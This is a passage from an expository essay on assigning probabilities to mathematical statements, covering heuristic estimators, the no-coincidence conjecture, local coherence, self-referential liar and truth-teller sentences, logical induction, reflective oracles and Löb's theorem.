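Mathematicians often do give a number for a single question, with reasons. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to describe this reasoning in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If we have probability estimates for A and B and know nothing about how the two are related, we presume they are independent and multiply to estimate the probability of "A and B". If we later notice a connection, we revise the estimate. The idea is old in number theory, and Christiano and colleagues credit Terence Tao with stating it explicitly in 2012. They ask for a program that makes and revises estimates in this way.

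Their example is the number of twin primes, but the method works just as well for counting the ways to write 1,000,000 as a sum of two primes, such as 17 + 999,983. A number of about the size of 1,000,000 has a 1 in ln 1,000,000 chance of being prime, or 1 in 13.8. If "x is prime" and "1,000,000 − x is prime" are independent, both hold with a chance of about 1 in 191. Over a million values of x, this gives 5,240 pairs. Each sum appears twice, once in each order, so the estimate is 2,620.

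But the two numbers are connected. If x is odd, so is 1,000,000 − x, so both are odd half the time. Independence predicts a quarter, so the estimate doubles. When divided by 3, 1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 1, so x must leave a remainder of 2 for neither number to be divisible by 3. This happens 1/3 of the time, while independence predicts 4/9, so the estimate falls by a quarter. The prime 5 divides 1,000,000, so it divides both numbers or neither, and the estimate rises again.

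| Consideration | Multiply by | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Independence alone | | 2,620 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 5,240 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 3,930 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 5/4 | 4,910 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | about 0.94 | 4,610 |
| Smaller numbers are prime more often | about 1.17 | 5,420 |

In the last row, each number x has its own chance of 1 in ln x instead of the single chance of 1 in 13.8. The final estimate requires no primality testing and is off by about a third of one percent from the true count of 5,402.

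The table also shows that a correct argument can make an estimate worse. After the correction for 2, the estimate was off by 162. The correction for 3 is valid, but it increased the error to 1,472. Christiano and colleagues think that no estimator can avoid this. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A is 1 should raise the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1 and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. Someone who wants to mislead the estimator can usually do so by choosing which valid arguments to present.

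They distinguish two ways in which such an estimate can be wrong. The first is by chance. About one twin prime pair should lie between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or two would not be surprising. The second is through a connection that nobody has noticed yet, which the probabilities don't account for. For example, if we presume that x being prime is independent of x+1 being prime, we get probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. A probability of 1 here therefore means "certain unless I have missed something", which is much weaker than its meaning in the other standards.

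### What a heuristic estimator would have to do

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof and reports whether the proof works. A *heuristic estimator*, as Christiano and colleagues define it, takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and efficiently outputs a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). It has to produce a guess even with no arguments at all. The probability of a sentence is the special case in which X is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. They want six properties:

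- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up: Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y), given the same arguments.
- For every proof that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or more, whatever other arguments come with it.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating arguments or changing their order changes nothing.
- If no argument connects X and Y, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X)·Ẽ(Y).

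The fourth and last properties are informal, since nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it connects two things. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six. A simple candidate takes proofs of upper and lower bounds on X and uses their midpoint as its estimate. Suppose there are two hard yes-or-no questions, and one can prove nothing about either. The candidate then gives each of the four possible combinations of answers an estimate of 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination is true. A more serious attempt tracks correlations between the parts of a logical circuit, but it often produces probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the desired property that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

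An estimate can depend on what we presume independent, and more careful drafting may not fix this. A number x is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and also if no prime up to √x divides it. If we treat divisibility by different primes as independent, then for x close to a million the first description gives a chance of about 4.1% and the second about 8.1%. The true frequency is about 7.2%. Christiano and colleagues recover the correct 1 in ln x from the first description by letting the estimate itself determine how common the smaller primes are. With the actual list of smaller primes, the answer is too low. Mathematicians know which version to trust because they know the prime number theorem. An estimator that had only the presumption of independence would need some other reason to prefer one description.

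Still, the informal method applies to many open problems. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters. They add that such judgments are easy to bias when no formal rule separates good arguments from bad ones.

### Must a coincidence have a reason?

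Arguments can settle what to believe only if there are enough of them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, for example, someone ought to be able to explain why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns a version of this proposal into a precise conjecture. The centre's work on heuristic arguments grew out of its research on how to explain the behaviour of neural networks.

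The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a string of 3n bits and never send two inputs to the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with that ending. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of an output ending the same way, so the chance that none does would be about e^(−2ⁿ), or roughly 1 in 10^445 for n = 10. Some circuits do have the property for simple reasons, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

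According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checking program that reads a circuit and a piece of advice no longer than some polynomial in the circuit's size. Every circuit with the property has some advice that makes the program accept it, while 99% of random circuits have none. The advice serves as the reason the circuit has the property. The program is a less strict kind of proof checker, because it may occasionally accept a circuit that lacks the property.

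The 99% is essential because a 100% version of the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that equality, which would mean that short proofs exist for a vast range of claims that something never happens. The Alignment Research Center expects that the 99% version, if true, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger ones under one further assumption.

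Jacob Hilton, who works on the programme, counts the possibilities of a given description length to judge how unlikely something must be before it needs an explanation. About a thousand possibilities take 10 bits to specify. If each should happen 1% of the time, about ten of them will happen, so an explanation is needed only if more than that happen.

*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) raises a doubt about the evidence for Gowers's principle. Mathematicians who believe the principle avoid lines of proof that would require an unreasonable coincidence. The coincidences they do study usually turn out to have reasons, but this may be because they refuse to look elsewhere. The principle could therefore be a good guide to the mathematics people do but false of mathematics as a whole. Counting cases can't settle this, since nobody examines the relevant ones.

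Progress has been firmer on the narrow problem of estimating a neural network's average output. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes a "matching sampling principle". Roughly, any neural network should have a short explanation of its structure from which a program can deduce the network's average output at least as accurately as by trying random inputs for the same length of time. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove something like this for networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and n units in each layer.

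The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and, without running any inputs through the network, works out approximate averages and correlations of the units' values layer by layer, ignoring more complicated interactions. For networks built from polynomial functions, the basic version matches random sampling up to a constant factor. An improved version is faster than sampling by a factor of n when the required error is small enough. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

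These theorems give a guarantee where there was only a loose presumption before, and no one has such a guarantee for the primes. But they hold on average over random weights, where there is little hidden structure to miss. The Alignment Research Center has since opened a public contest to improve the algorithms. A general estimator with the six properties would have to handle networks, primes and circuits, and recognise spurious arguments about each.

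### Coherence within a finite set

No formula of arithmetic can satisfy Haim Gaifman's condition on "for all" sentences, but he proposed a much more modest requirement in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). The laws of probability need to hold only locally, within the finite set of sentences and inferences that the reasoner has considered. This resembles Hacking's rule that the laws apply only as far as a person's knowledge of logic extends, but Gaifman states the limit explicitly.

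In the number plate example, suppose the reasoner is considering "it is prime" and "7 divides it", and has noticed that they can't both be true. She gives them probabilities of 24% and 1/7. Then she does the division, finds a remainder of 5, and rules out the second sentence. Her probability for the first must rise to 24% ÷ 6/7, or 28%. In fact 271 divides the number, so if she tries 271, that probability must fall to 0. Until then, this fact doesn't affect her probabilities, because it isn't among the things she has considered. So local coherence permits doubt about a decidable sentence and explains how a calculation can change her mind.

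It does not explain why she should have started at 24%. Starting at 80% would be just as consistent with 1/7, since the two add up to less than 1, and the same division would then take her to 93%. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to a similar idea, that a reasoner on day n need only be certain of the theorems with proofs of at most n symbols.

Local coherence also doesn't determine how to revise probabilities after a new inference. Suppose she gives A 0.6 and B 0.7 and then discovers that they exclude each other. The probabilities add up to 1.3, so she has to lower at least one of them. She could lower A to 0.3, or B to 0.4, or both by smaller amounts, and local coherence allows each of these.

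Meeting the standard can also take a lot of computation. If the inferences she accepts include all of elementary logic, then 300 unrelated sentences have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of truth values, which is more than 10^90. For complicated sentences built out of these, no known efficient method can always tell whether a list of probabilities is coherent. She can avoid this problem by counting only the inferences she has drawn, but each inference she leaves out removes a constraint on her answers.

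### The digit of pi and the consistency of arithmetic

The three standards and logical induction give these answers to the first two test questions.

| Standard | The 10^100th digit of pi is a 7 | PA is consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.1 at nearly all remote positions, if no efficient method predicts the digits; no verdict on this one | No verdict, since it is a single question |
| Heuristic argument | 0.1, until someone finds a reason for another figure | Depends on the default and on which proofs count as arguments |
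| Local coherence | Any number that fits her other probabilities | Any number, unless she has considered a proof from axioms she accepts |
| Logical induction | 0.1 far enough along a list of such digits, on a similar assumption | Strictly between 0 and 1 in the limit |

All the standards allow a probability of one in ten that the digit of pi is a 7, and all except local coherence give some reason for it. Kosoy's reason is that 0.1 keeps the average error low. For Christiano and colleagues, 0.1 is the figure to use when nobody has found a connection between pi and the decimal system that favours a 7. Only the heuristic approach gives a reason that concerns this particular digit, but it is also the only standard that no program is known to meet.

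Consistency is much harder for them. Kosoy doubts that there is a meaningful probability for sentences whose truth nobody can check in a time fixed beforehand. One could try to get round this by asking, for each k, whether PA has a proof of a contradiction with at most k symbols. The program that always answers "no" is perfect if PA is consistent, and the program that always answers "yes" is perfect for all large k if PA is inconsistent. The standard therefore can't help someone choose between these programs unless they already know whether PA is consistent.

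The presumption of independence can give a very poor estimate for "PA is consistent". If we treat the sentence as infinitely many independent claims, one for each number that might code a contradiction, and give each the same tiny chance of failing, the probability that all of them hold is 0. Christiano and colleagues mention that a crude default of this kind gives 0 to almost every "for all" sentence, and they call it very bad. To justify a higher probability, we would need a reason to think the chance of failure shrinks quickly as the numbers grow. An estimator that respects proofs in set theory would have to assign 1 once it is given the standard proof that PA is consistent, but one that respects only proofs in PA would not, and the definition leaves the choice of proof system open.

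### Whether the standards coincide

Local coherence and logical induction fail the coincidence test, because a reasoner can meet either standard without meeting the other. The reasoner who assigns a price of 0.2 to the claim that a remote digit of pi is a 7, for every such digit, can be locally coherent forever, but traders will exploit her if only one in ten of those digits is a 7. A logical inductor's early prices can break the laws of probability, even between two sentences it prices on the same day.

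Average error comes closer. On a list of sentences in which one in ten is true and no efficient method can find a pattern, an optimal estimator and a logical inductor both end up assigning probabilities near 0.1. But an optimal estimator has to be efficient, whereas a logical inductor may take as long as it needs each day. An optimal estimator may also keep making rare, predictable mistakes that would disqualify a logical inductor, since their effect on average error becomes negligible. Comparing the two standards fully would require first translating a distribution over inputs into a list of sentences assigned probabilities day by day, and there are many ways to do that.

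Heuristic estimators differ from logical inductors in how they treat heuristic arguments. According to Christiano and colleagues, a logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because it found the argument from independence. It would give weight to such arguments only after they had a record of predicting well. A heuristic estimator should give the conjecture a probability of almost 1 as soon as it has the argument. If PA could neither prove nor disprove the conjecture, a logical inductor over PA would remain uncertain about it forever.

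The Alignment Research Center describes an even sharper contrast between deduction and learning from cases. Suppose an argument suggests that a program's average output is 0, but we run it on a hundred of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and get 1 every time. Someone who learns from samples will conclude that the average is close to 1. The centre's deductive estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has been given a hundred outputs but no reason why the others should be like them. For 100-bit inputs, this estimate is less than one in 10^28.

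## Questions about the reasoner's own answer

The 10^100th digit of pi is the same whatever probability a reasoner gives it, but the truth of a liar-type or truth-teller sentence depends on her answer. For such a sentence, she needs a stable answer, meaning a probability that remains justified once she has adopted it.

The liar-type sentence is true exactly when she gives it a probability below 0.8 on day n. Let f(x) be 1 if giving it probability x makes the sentence true, and 0 if it makes it false. Then f(x) is 1 for every x below 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knew x would want to answer f(x), so a stable answer has to be a fixed point, a number for which f(x) = x. There is no fixed point here, because f only takes the values 0 and 1, and answering 0 makes the sentence true while answering 1 makes it false. For the truth-teller sentence, f(x) is 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise,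 so both 0 and 1 are fixed points.

If f were continuous, Brouwer's theorem would guarantee at least one fixed point. The liar-type sentence has none because f jumps from 1 to 0 at the threshold. Probabilistic reflection, logical induction and reflective oracles all fill in the values between 1 and 0, which creates a fixed point at 0.8. In 2013, Michael Caie proposed a more drastic solution, letting the reasoner break the laws of probability.

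### Caie's case for incoherent probabilities

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example by Hilary Greaves about an employee, Alice. Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if she gives her own promotion a probability below 0.5. She is bad at acting, so he can tell what she really thinks.

Suppose Alice obeys the laws of probability, knows her own probabilities, and is certain that her boss will promote her if and only if she gives the promotion a probability below 0.5. If she gives it a probability below 0.5, she knows this, so she is certain of the promotion and gives it a probability of 1. If she gives it 0.5 or more, she is certain that the boss will pass her over, so she gives it a probability of 0. Both cases are contradictory, so she must give up either the laws of probability or her perfect self-knowledge.

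Caie argued that the reasoner should give up the laws of probability because doing so makes her more accurate. We can measure her error by adding the squared errors of her probabilities for "the boss will promote me" and its negation.

| Probability of promotion | Probability of no promotion | Does the boss promote her? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
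| 0.7 | 0.3 | No | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The first three pairs are coherent. A coherent pair x and 1 − x has an error of 2x² if x is at least 0.5 and 2(1 − x)² otherwise, so its error is at least 0.50. The incoherent pair in the last row has an error of 0.25, which is lower than that of any other pair.

Campbell-Moore shows that the same reasoning has odd consequences. Suppose the boss promotes Alice exactly if her probability of being promoted is above −1/4 and below 1/2. If we allow negative probabilities, her best answer is −1/4, which has an error of 1/16, while every answer from 0 to 1 has an error of at least 1/4. So the rule cannot explain why probabilities should lie between 0 and 1. It can also require different probabilities for two sentences that are obviously equivalent.

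Giving up the laws of probability doesn't preserve Alice's self-knowledge either. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when she gives it a probability of *at most* 0.5. Her most accurate answer is 0.5, which makes the sentence true. Her probability is then at most 0.5, but she is only half sure that it is.

The best answer also depends on how one measures error. Campbell-Moore constructs a sentence that is true if Alice either gives it at most 0.5, or gives it at most 0.6 and its negation at least 0.2. Answering 0.6 and 0.2 has a total squared error of 0.20, which is lower than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 and 0. If we add up the absolute errors instead, answering 0.5 and 0 is better, with a total of 0.5 compared with 0.6. Similar examples exist for most pairs of error measures, so making Caie's rule canonical would first require showing that one measure is the right one.

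Campbell-Moore answers Caie by distinguishing how accurate Alice would be if she adopted a belief state from how accurate that state is, given how things stand. Konek and Levinstein, and separately Carr, had drawn this distinction in response to Greaves. Only the second kind of accuracy should count, because beliefs ought to fit the world, and a belief is no better for making the world fit it. Suppose Alice currently gives her promotion 1/3 and its negation 2/3. The boss will then promote her, so the most accurate state, given how things stand, is 1 for the promotion and 0 for its negation. Caie would have her move to 0.5 and 1, in which case she is not promoted but has a better accuracy score than any coherent pair could give her.

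The reply seems right about what beliefs are for, and it removes Caie's reason for incoherence. But it doesn't settle what Alice should believe. If she moves to credence 1 that she'll be promoted and 0 that she won't, the boss passes her over and the most accurate credences become 0 and 1. If she moves to those, he promotes her, and she has to move back.

Alice could instead use her current probabilities to calculate the expected error of each state. Every coherent pair then has the lowest expected error by its own probabilities, so this version doesn't give her an answer either. Campbell-Moore objects that it is also too lenient. It allows Sophie to be certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that she is certain it landed heads.

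Bowen (2021) argues that someone in this position should suspend judgement and represent her attitude with imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The set {0, 1} is stable in a sense, because f turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which leaves the set unchanged. This describes Alice's predicament well but does not give her a single probability.

### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

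Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász kept the laws of probability and relaxed the demand for self-knowledge. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. They add a symbol P to the language, which stands for the reasoner's own probabilities, and require the following for every sentence s and all fractions a and b:

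if a < P(s) < b, then P("a < P(s) < b") = 1.

If the reasoner gives s a probability of 0.3, she is certain that this probability lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and within any smaller margin around 0.3. She doesn't have to be certain that it is exactly 0.3.

Let L be a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner's probability for it, P(L), is below 0.8. If P(L) were below 0.8, she would be certain of that, so she would be certain of L and P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were above 0.8, she would be certain that L is false, and P(L) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(L) is exactly 0.8. If she knew this exact value, she would be certain that L is false, and P(L) would be 0. But she only knows that P(L) is extremely close to 0.8. She gives an 80% chance to its being slightly below 0.8 and a 20% chance to its being 0.8 or slightly above, so her probability for L is 0.8.

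The reasoner can, without contradiction, give an 80% chance to P(L) being below 0.8 while being certain, for every positive fraction, that P(L) is not below 0.8 by that much. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these certainties, and any finite number of them still allows P(L) to be slightly below 0.8. In the models that make up the 80%, P(L) is below 0.8 by an infinitesimal amount, smaller than every positive fraction.

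The proof that such probabilities exist uses Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to functions whose output can be a whole range of values. The proof maps any coherent probabilities P to the set of all coherent probabilities that assign probability 1 to the true interval statements about P. If P(L) is below 0.8, everything in this set gives L probability 1. If P(L) is above 0.8, everything in it gives L probability 0. If P(L) is exactly 0.8, the probability can be split between the two sides in any proportion, so the set includes every value from 0 to 1 for L. These values fill in the jump between 1 and 0, and Kakutani's theorem then guarantees a P that belongs to the set it is mapped to.

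*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* observes that the theorem shows such probabilities should exist but not how to compute them. No program can compute them, because they are coherent over arithmetic. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* constructs probabilities of this kind that a program can approach in the limit, although it can never compute how close it is. P is then a formula that describes the construction itself, rather than an extra symbol.

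The axioms might now prove something about the construction that makes the interval statements impossible to satisfy. To prevent this, the construction first searches for a proof that it will *not* behave in some particular way. If it finds one, it behaves in that way, so no such proof exists if the axioms are consistent. But this also means that the axioms can prove hardly anything specific about the reasoner's probabilities, so they are little help in reasoning about her in detail.

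She may be certain of every individual interval statement that is true of her, but *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that she must give probability 0 to the general claim that she is coherent and meets the interval condition for all sentences. Let M be a sentence that is true exactly when P(M) is below 1. If P(M) were below 1, she would be certain of that and hence of M, so P(M) must be 1. She can follow this reasoning herself, so she can see that the general claim implies that P(M) is 1 and therefore that M is false. Since P(M) is 1, she gives "M is false" probability 0, so she must give the general claim probability 0 too, even though it is true.

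### Why the price of a liar-type sentence settles at its threshold

For logical inductors, which a program can compute, the corresponding result concerns a sequence of sentences. For each day n, let Lₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this price tends to 0.8 as n grows, and call the result paradox resistance.

The price can't stay anywhere else because a trader could exploit a reasoner who set it too low or too high forever. If the price is 0.7, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys a share for 70 cents will have a dollar once someone computes that day's price. If the price is 0.9, the sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share keeps the 90 cents.

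Traders in logical induction can't profit when the price is close to 0.8, because their orders have to vary continuously with the price, so they can only switch gradually from buying to selling. A trader who could switch abruptly, buying a share whenever the price was below 0.8 and selling one otherwise, would win every day. Campbell-Moore uses this kind of bet to show that someone in Alice's position will lose money whatever probabilities she adopts, and concludes that she shouldn't bet on them.

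Suppose a trader buys 100 × (0.8 − p) shares at price p. It buys one share at 0.79, nothing at 0.80, and sells one share at 0.81. If it is the only trader, the price settles at 0.80. Suppose a second trader expects the sentence to be true and buys one share at any price. The reasoner has to find a price at which their orders cancel out, which is 0.81. But at 0.81 the sentence is false, so the second trader loses 81 cents. Making the first trader's order a thousand times steeper moves the price to 0.80001, and the second trader still loses. A trader who instead sold one share every day would also lose money, because the sales would push the price just below 0.8 and make the sentence true.

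So the price ends up very near 0.8, and which side of 0.8 it falls on depends on the combined orders of all the traders. No efficient trader has time to compute the side before placing its order. It also can't make its order switch according to the side, because the order would then have to jump as the price crossed 0.8. To such a trader, Lₙ looks like a coin toss that comes up true 80% of the time. If some efficient method picked out a thousand days on which 900 of the sentences were true, a trader could buy one share on each of those days for about $800 in total and collect $900. The criterion forbids the reasoner from offering such opportunities forever, so the fraction of all the sentences that are true must keep returning to about 0.8.

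Caie's argument would support a different answer. A reasoner who wanted a small squared error on these sentences could give each a probability of 0.79999. They would then all be true, and her squared error on each would be about 0.04. A logical inductor is off by 0.2 on the 80% that are true and by 0.8 on the 20% that are false, so its average squared error is about 0.16. But the more accurate reasoner fails the criterion, because she sells shares that are always worth a dollar for 80 cents. Resistance to exploitation and this form of accuracy therefore fail the coincidence test on liar-type sentences.

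A logical inductor's knowledge of its own prices is also slightly imprecise, as in probabilistic reflection. For sentences far enough along an efficiently computable list, if a sentence's day-n price lies inside some range by a sufficient margin, the price of "the day-n price lies in this range" will be near 1. The required margin shrinks over time but never disappears.

The same applies to later prices. A logical inductor that learned it would later price a sentence above 0.95 would generally price it at 0.95 or more today. But suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price on some later day is below 0.5. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, its price today is close to 0 conditional on the later price being *exactly* 0.5, but about 0.5 conditional on the later price being extremely close to 0.5.

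### Oracles that randomise

In logical induction, the sentence Lₙ is either true or false and only looks random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced real randomness in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). They wanted a foundation for game theory in which the players are ordinary parts of one another's surroundings, and so have to predict one another. This fails if the players are ordinary programs, for the reason Turing found. Given any program that tries to predict all the others, another program can run that predictor on its own code and do the opposite of what is predicted.

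A reflective oracle is an idealised source that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability above p?" The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above one half. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let q be the probability that it outputs 1.

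- If q is above 1/2, the oracle answers yes, so the program always outputs 0 and q is 0, which is a contradiction.
- If q is below 1/2, the oracle answers no, so the program always outputs 1 and q is 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer yes with some probability r. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − r, which equals 1/2 only if r is 1/2.

The contrary program must therefore output 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle must answer its question by tossing a fair coin. If the threshold is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.8, and the oracle answers yes with probability 0.2.

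The oracle's answer is exact and correct, because the program outputs 1 with the probability the oracle gives. But this solves a slightly different problem from the one facing a reasoner who follows a deterministic program. Once she gives her liar-type sentence a definite probability, the sentence is definitely true or false. The oracle avoids this difficulty by making the program's behaviour random.

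### Truth-teller sentences have several stable answers

A program could instead repeat the oracle's answer rather than contradict it. It asks whether q, its probability of outputting 1, is above 1/2, and outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if the answer is no. If q is above 1/2, the oracle answers yes, the program always outputs 1, and q is 1. If q is below 1/2, the oracle answers no and q is 0. If q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer by tossing a fair coin, which makes q equal to 1/2. The definition of a reflective oracle therefore allows q to be 0, 1/2 or 1.

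The answer 1/2 is stable only if the oracle's coin is exactly fair. If the coin came up yes 51% of the time, the program would output 1 with probability 0.51, which is above one half, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Excluding 1/2 for this reason would still leave a choice between 0 and 1, and wanting to treat 0 and 1 alike is an equally good reason to choose 1/2.

Probabilistic reflection allows the same three values for a sentence T that is true exactly when P(T) is above 0.5. The proof in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* shows how arbitrary a choice between them can be. One version of its construction lists all sentences in some order and starts with every probability assignment that meets the interval condition. It keeps the assignments that give the first sentence the lowest value, then the ones among these that give the second sentence the lowest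 value, and so on. T gets probability 0 if it comes first on the list, but 1 if "not T" comes first, because "not T" then gets 0.

The logical induction criterion also allows more than one answer. For each day n, let Tₙ be true exactly when its price that day is above 0.5. At a price of 0.3 the sentence is false, so a trader gains 30 cents by selling a share, which pushes the price down. At 0.7 it is true, so a trader gains 30 cents by buying a share, which pushes the price up. Traders can't exploit a reasoner whose prices for these sentences drop quickly to 0, or one whose prices rise quickly to 1. Prices near 0.5 can also satisfy the criterion if they are close enough to it and fall on either side equally often, in no pattern that an efficient trader could detect.

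The algorithm that builds a logical inductor picks one of these answers, and the choice depends on details such as the traders' weights and the order in which the algorithm tries prices.

Some questions have far more than three stable answers. For example, a share might pay whatever price the reasoner sets for it that day, so if she sets 37 cents, it pays 37 cents. Every price from $0 to $1 is then a correct estimate of what the share is worth, and no trader can make or lose money on it.

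### Löb's theorem and self-fulfilling proofs

Logicians met a similar question long before anyone asked it about probabilities. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence H for which PA proves "H is true if and only if PA proves H". At first sight H looks like a truth-teller sentence, since it seems that H could consistently be either true and provable in PA or false and unprovable.

PA proves H. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955: if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S is true", then PA proves S. One can derive the result for H from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

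1. Suppose that PA does not prove H. Then adding "not H" to the axioms of PA gives a consistent theory.
2. This new theory proves that H is false, and therefore, by the definition of H, that PA does not prove H.
3. But if PA does not prove H, then PA with "not H" added is consistent. PA can carry out this step itself, so the new theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent theory that contains PA can do that. So the supposition in the first step is false, and PA proves H.

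H differs from a truth-teller sentence because the axioms and rules of PA determine in advance whether H is a theorem. A reasoner's probability for her truth-teller sentence is not fixed in advance, since it depends on which procedure she follows. Provability is also asymmetric, unlike probability. A reasoner can give a sentence probability 0 as easily as 1, but PA has no general way to prove that a sentence is unprovable, because any such proof would also prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do if it is consistent.

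*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove a version of Löb's theorem that would apply to truth-teller sentences. In the most direct version, a reasoner who is certain of "if P(S) is above 0.5, then S is true" would also be certain of S. The sentence T is a counterexample, because the reasoner is certain of that if-then statement for T by the definition of T, yet she can give T probability 0 without breaking the laws of probability or the interval condition.

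The contrast matters when two programs try to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that the opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues had shown that two copies of this program cooperate once k is large enough, although one might expect them to defect because each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. Duclaux and colleagues have rebuilt this theory in Lean so that a computer can check its proofs.

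Suppose instead that each program cooperates if it assigns a probability above 0.5 to its copy cooperating. If both assign a high probability, both cooperate, and if both assign a low one, both defect. Their predictions are correct in either case. Levine suggested that such programs could act on the prices of a logical inductor, but we would need some further reason to expect them to cooperate rather than defect.

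### Predictors that can predict themselves

Solomonoff's ideal predictor is sure to keep up with every computable predictor, but it is not itself computable. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that giving programs access to an ordinary oracle doesn't help, because the best predictor for sources that use the oracle needs something stronger than that oracle. With a reflective oracle, however, some program that uses the oracle to predict sequences of zeros and ones dominates every source that uses the same oracle, and is itself one of those sources.

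This lets the predictor handle a source that uses the oracle to look up the next forecast and then outputs whichever bit the forecast makes less likely. Because the source uses the oracle, the predictor dominates it and must eventually forecast it well. The source makes every forecast wrong except exactly 1/2, where the oracle answers by a fair coin toss, so from some point on the forecasts must be exactly 1/2. Dominance also implies that if the shortest description of the source has 500 bits, the expected number of earlier forecasts that are wrong by 1/2 or more is at most about 700.

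Kusum uses this self-reference to solve a problem about partial patterns. Suppose that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no rule. A good predictor should learn to forecast the repeated bits, but Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to do so. They constructed a sequence in which the other bits depend on the predictor's forecasts and keep misleading it.

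The reflective predictor always learns such a pattern. To prove this, Kusum considers a rival that follows the rule for the repeated bits and copies the predictor's forecasts for the other bits. Because it copies the predictor, the rival also uses the reflective oracle, so the predictor dominates it. The two give the same forecasts for the other bits, so the rival can gain an advantage only on the repeated ones. Dominance limits this advantage, so the predictor's forecasts for the repeated bits must approach certainty.

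A similar argument shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If it gives infinitely many bits a probability between, say, 0.6 and 0.7 of being a 1, the fraction of 1s among those bits eventually gets arbitrarily close to that range. Forecasts near the ends of the range have to count for less, so that the weighting is continuous. Otherwise, a contrary source could again exploit the exact boundary.

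*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. It is motivated by the problem of training AI systems that interact. To predict another agent, an agent has to account for the other's predictions of it, which depend on its own predictions of the other, and so on without end. This regress doesn't prevent the agents' predictions from converging to the truth if each agent's hypotheses include the true description of the world, with both agents in it. Reflective oracles make it possible for the hypotheses to include such a description as well as every computable world.

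But correct predictions don't determine what the agents will do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to an equilibrium, in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs. Two agents who only want to match each other's choice of left or right have at least two such equilibria, and perfect predictions of each other don't determine which one they should aim for.

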